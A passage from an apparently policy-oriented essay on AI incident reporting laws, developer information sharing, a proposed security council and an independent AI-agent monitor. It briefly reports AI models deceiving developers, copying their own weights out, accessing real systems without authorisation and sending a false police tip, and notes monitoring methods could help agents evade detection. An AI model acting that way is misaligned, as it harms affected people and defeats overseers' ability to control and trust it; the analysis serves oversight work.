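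The category for cybersecurity breaches includes a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. The rule applies even if nobody died or was injured, so it can cover a precursor of something much worse. It also seems to cover a cyberattack like the one on Hugging Face.

The code also covers near misses, but a company has to report them only as background to a serious incident, when the two seem connected. Even then, the initial report doesn't have to include them, and the final report is due up to 60 days after the company resolves the incident. *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a summary by the law firm act legal, explains that the Commission wants companies to record possible warning signs continuously because such information is easily lost. In most cases, though, companies don't have to share these records.

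The second set of EU rules covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. These rules were delayed and will apply from December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reporting duty as an "early warning system", but the duty begins only after a fault has directly or indirectly led to serious harm. Like syndromic surveillance, it can therefore warn only of later cases.

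| Rules | Time to report | Signs before harm that they cover |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days | A model deceiving its developer |
| New York | 72 hours | The same |
| Illinois | 72 hours | The same, in the Senate's version |
| EU, general-purpose models | 2–15 days | A model copying itself out; near misses only as background |
| EU, high-risk systems | 2–15 days | None |

The Commission defends the narrow scope of the high-risk rules by arguing that broader rules would send authorities reports that need no action. This worry is reasonable, but the number of such reports would depend on how the law defines a near miss. Anthropic's search of its test runs in July found only six cases of unauthorised access to real systems, few enough for any regulator to read. A duty to report every suspicious line of a model's reasoning would produce far more reports. Nuclear regulators use a definition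 somewhere between these two and had 165 reports to screen in 2024.

Large developers must regularly send the three American states summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. These summaries might reveal a dangerous ability or a weak control before anyone is hurt, but they rely on the company's own assessments.

Incident reports also depend on what a company notices. California's 15-day reporting period begins when the developer discovers the incident, so a company that rarely checks its records has less to report. Anthropic took about two months to find and report Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police. The independent audits that Illinois will require from 2028 may expose some poor monitoring, although they mainly check whether a company follows the law and its own safety framework.

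Other developers may learn little from the reports. According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain California's reports through records requests, and the versions legislators receive may leave out trade secrets. The state will publish an anonymised summary each year from 2027. A company whose model has the same fault as a competitor's could wait months for a summary that may not describe the fault.

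### Sharing signs between competitors

Companies can get warnings from one another much sooner than from an annual summary. In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for the largest AI developers, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying abilities. Easterly's former agency ran a broader scheme, the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, in which technology companies, infrastructure operators and officials exchanged warnings and planned defences. She calls it imperfect but says it showed that fierce competitors will cooperate on security.

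Sharing works best for technical signs. If one company finds a malicious program or a pattern of fake registrations, others can search for it without learning anything about the first company's customers. Sharing the names of banned users is riskier. Suppose five companies each wrongly ban 1,000 different people. Without sharing, 5,000 people each lose one service, but if every company copies the others' bans, all 5,000 lose all five. The police may also mistake five bans for five independent judgements when four of the companies only copied the first.

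Competition law is another obstacle, because rivals who agree not to serve a customer may be breaking it. In September 2026, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. The suit could make company lawyers more cautious about joint safety work of any kind.

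Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance seems enough for sharing technical signs, but a shared list of banned people would need stronger protection for both the companies and the people listed.

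Members of a voluntary exchange can also withhold information that embarrasses them. Bollinger and colleagues recommend treating AI companies as interested parties, even when they publish safety information. A company may exaggerate a model's misbehaviour to make the model seem powerful, or play it down to protect a product launch.

### A channel with China and a weekly council

After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. The channel could help if an American agent accidentally broke into a Chinese company's systems and the Chinese government mistook it for a deliberate attack. But a government can only pass on what it knows, and in the Hugging Face case, the US government could not have learned from OpenAI in the first few days that the agents were OpenAI's. Each government would also have to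 believe the other's explanation, even though a government that had attacked deliberately would also say its agent did it by accident. Sharing precursors would be even harder, because a near miss reveals a weakness that the other side could exploit.

Easterly proposes a council within the American government that would meet weekly. Technical leaders from the main AI companies would join senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and new abilities, including those of open-weight and foreign models. They would ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation is and what the government should do now if it is true.

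Each meeting would produce a classified assessment with the evidence for and against each scenario. It would go to one senior White House official, who could order more testing, convene an emergency response or alert the president. Easterly believes this would need no new agency or law.

Making one person responsible is the best part of the proposal. Warnings need a decision maker who is willing to listen, as Dahl argued, and AI incidents currently have no obvious decision maker. The council could also look at near misses that the reporting laws don't cover.

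Easterly's historical argument is weaker. She cites the warnings before the September 11 attacks, the Challenger explosion, the 2008 financial crisis and the Fukushima meltdown, but she doesn't count similar warnings that weren't followed by a disaster. A council that looks each week for the most dangerous plausible explanation will usually find one. If one assessment in ten wrongly calls for emergency action, the official will get about five false alarms a year and may stop listening, as Elazar's colleagues did in 1973.

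The council would also depend on companies to report their own bad news, and classification would keep outsiders from checking those reports. Company leaders would meet every week with officials whose decisions affect their business, and could use those meetings to argue against regulation or draw attention to a competitor's problems.

### An independent monitor

Bollinger and colleagues propose an international monitor that would depend less on the companies. It would gather public evidence of what AI agents are doing, look for departures from authorised behaviour and warn governments and researchers before the situation became irreversible. It would not regulate anyone or manage emergencies. Universities, civil society groups and individual investigators could contribute, and government AI safety institutes would help it obtain information that companies do not publish.

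Bollinger and colleagues estimate the cost at about $50 million over the first two to three years, funded mostly by philanthropic foundations. They would treat company money with suspicion even if it came through an intermediary. They also suggest limiting the share that any one funder or region can provide, because foundations do not answer to voters, can change their priorities quickly and are concentrated in the United States and Britain.

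The body's greatest weakness is that it could not compel anyone to give it data. It could collect users' published conversations, but the most revealing records would remain with AI and cloud companies. Bollinger and colleagues accept that only regulation is likely to change this. The companies could offer computing or staff, but relying on their help would make it harder for the body to criticise them.

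Giving the monitor more access would make it more dangerous. The full system that Bollinger and colleagues describe would use satellite images, energy use, financial activity and communications between agents, and would look for extremists trying to get access to AI. A system built to watch software would then collect records about people, because people own the accounts and send the payments. It would also attract spies, and anything it published about its methods could help an agent or an attacker avoid detection.

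Such a system would be hard to shut down, because its supporters could credit the monitoring if no disaster occurs and ask for more data if one does. Bollinger and colleagues want the monitor to be independent of any single country's jurisdiction so that no government can control it. But someone the monitor wrongly identified as a threat might then have no court to turn to.
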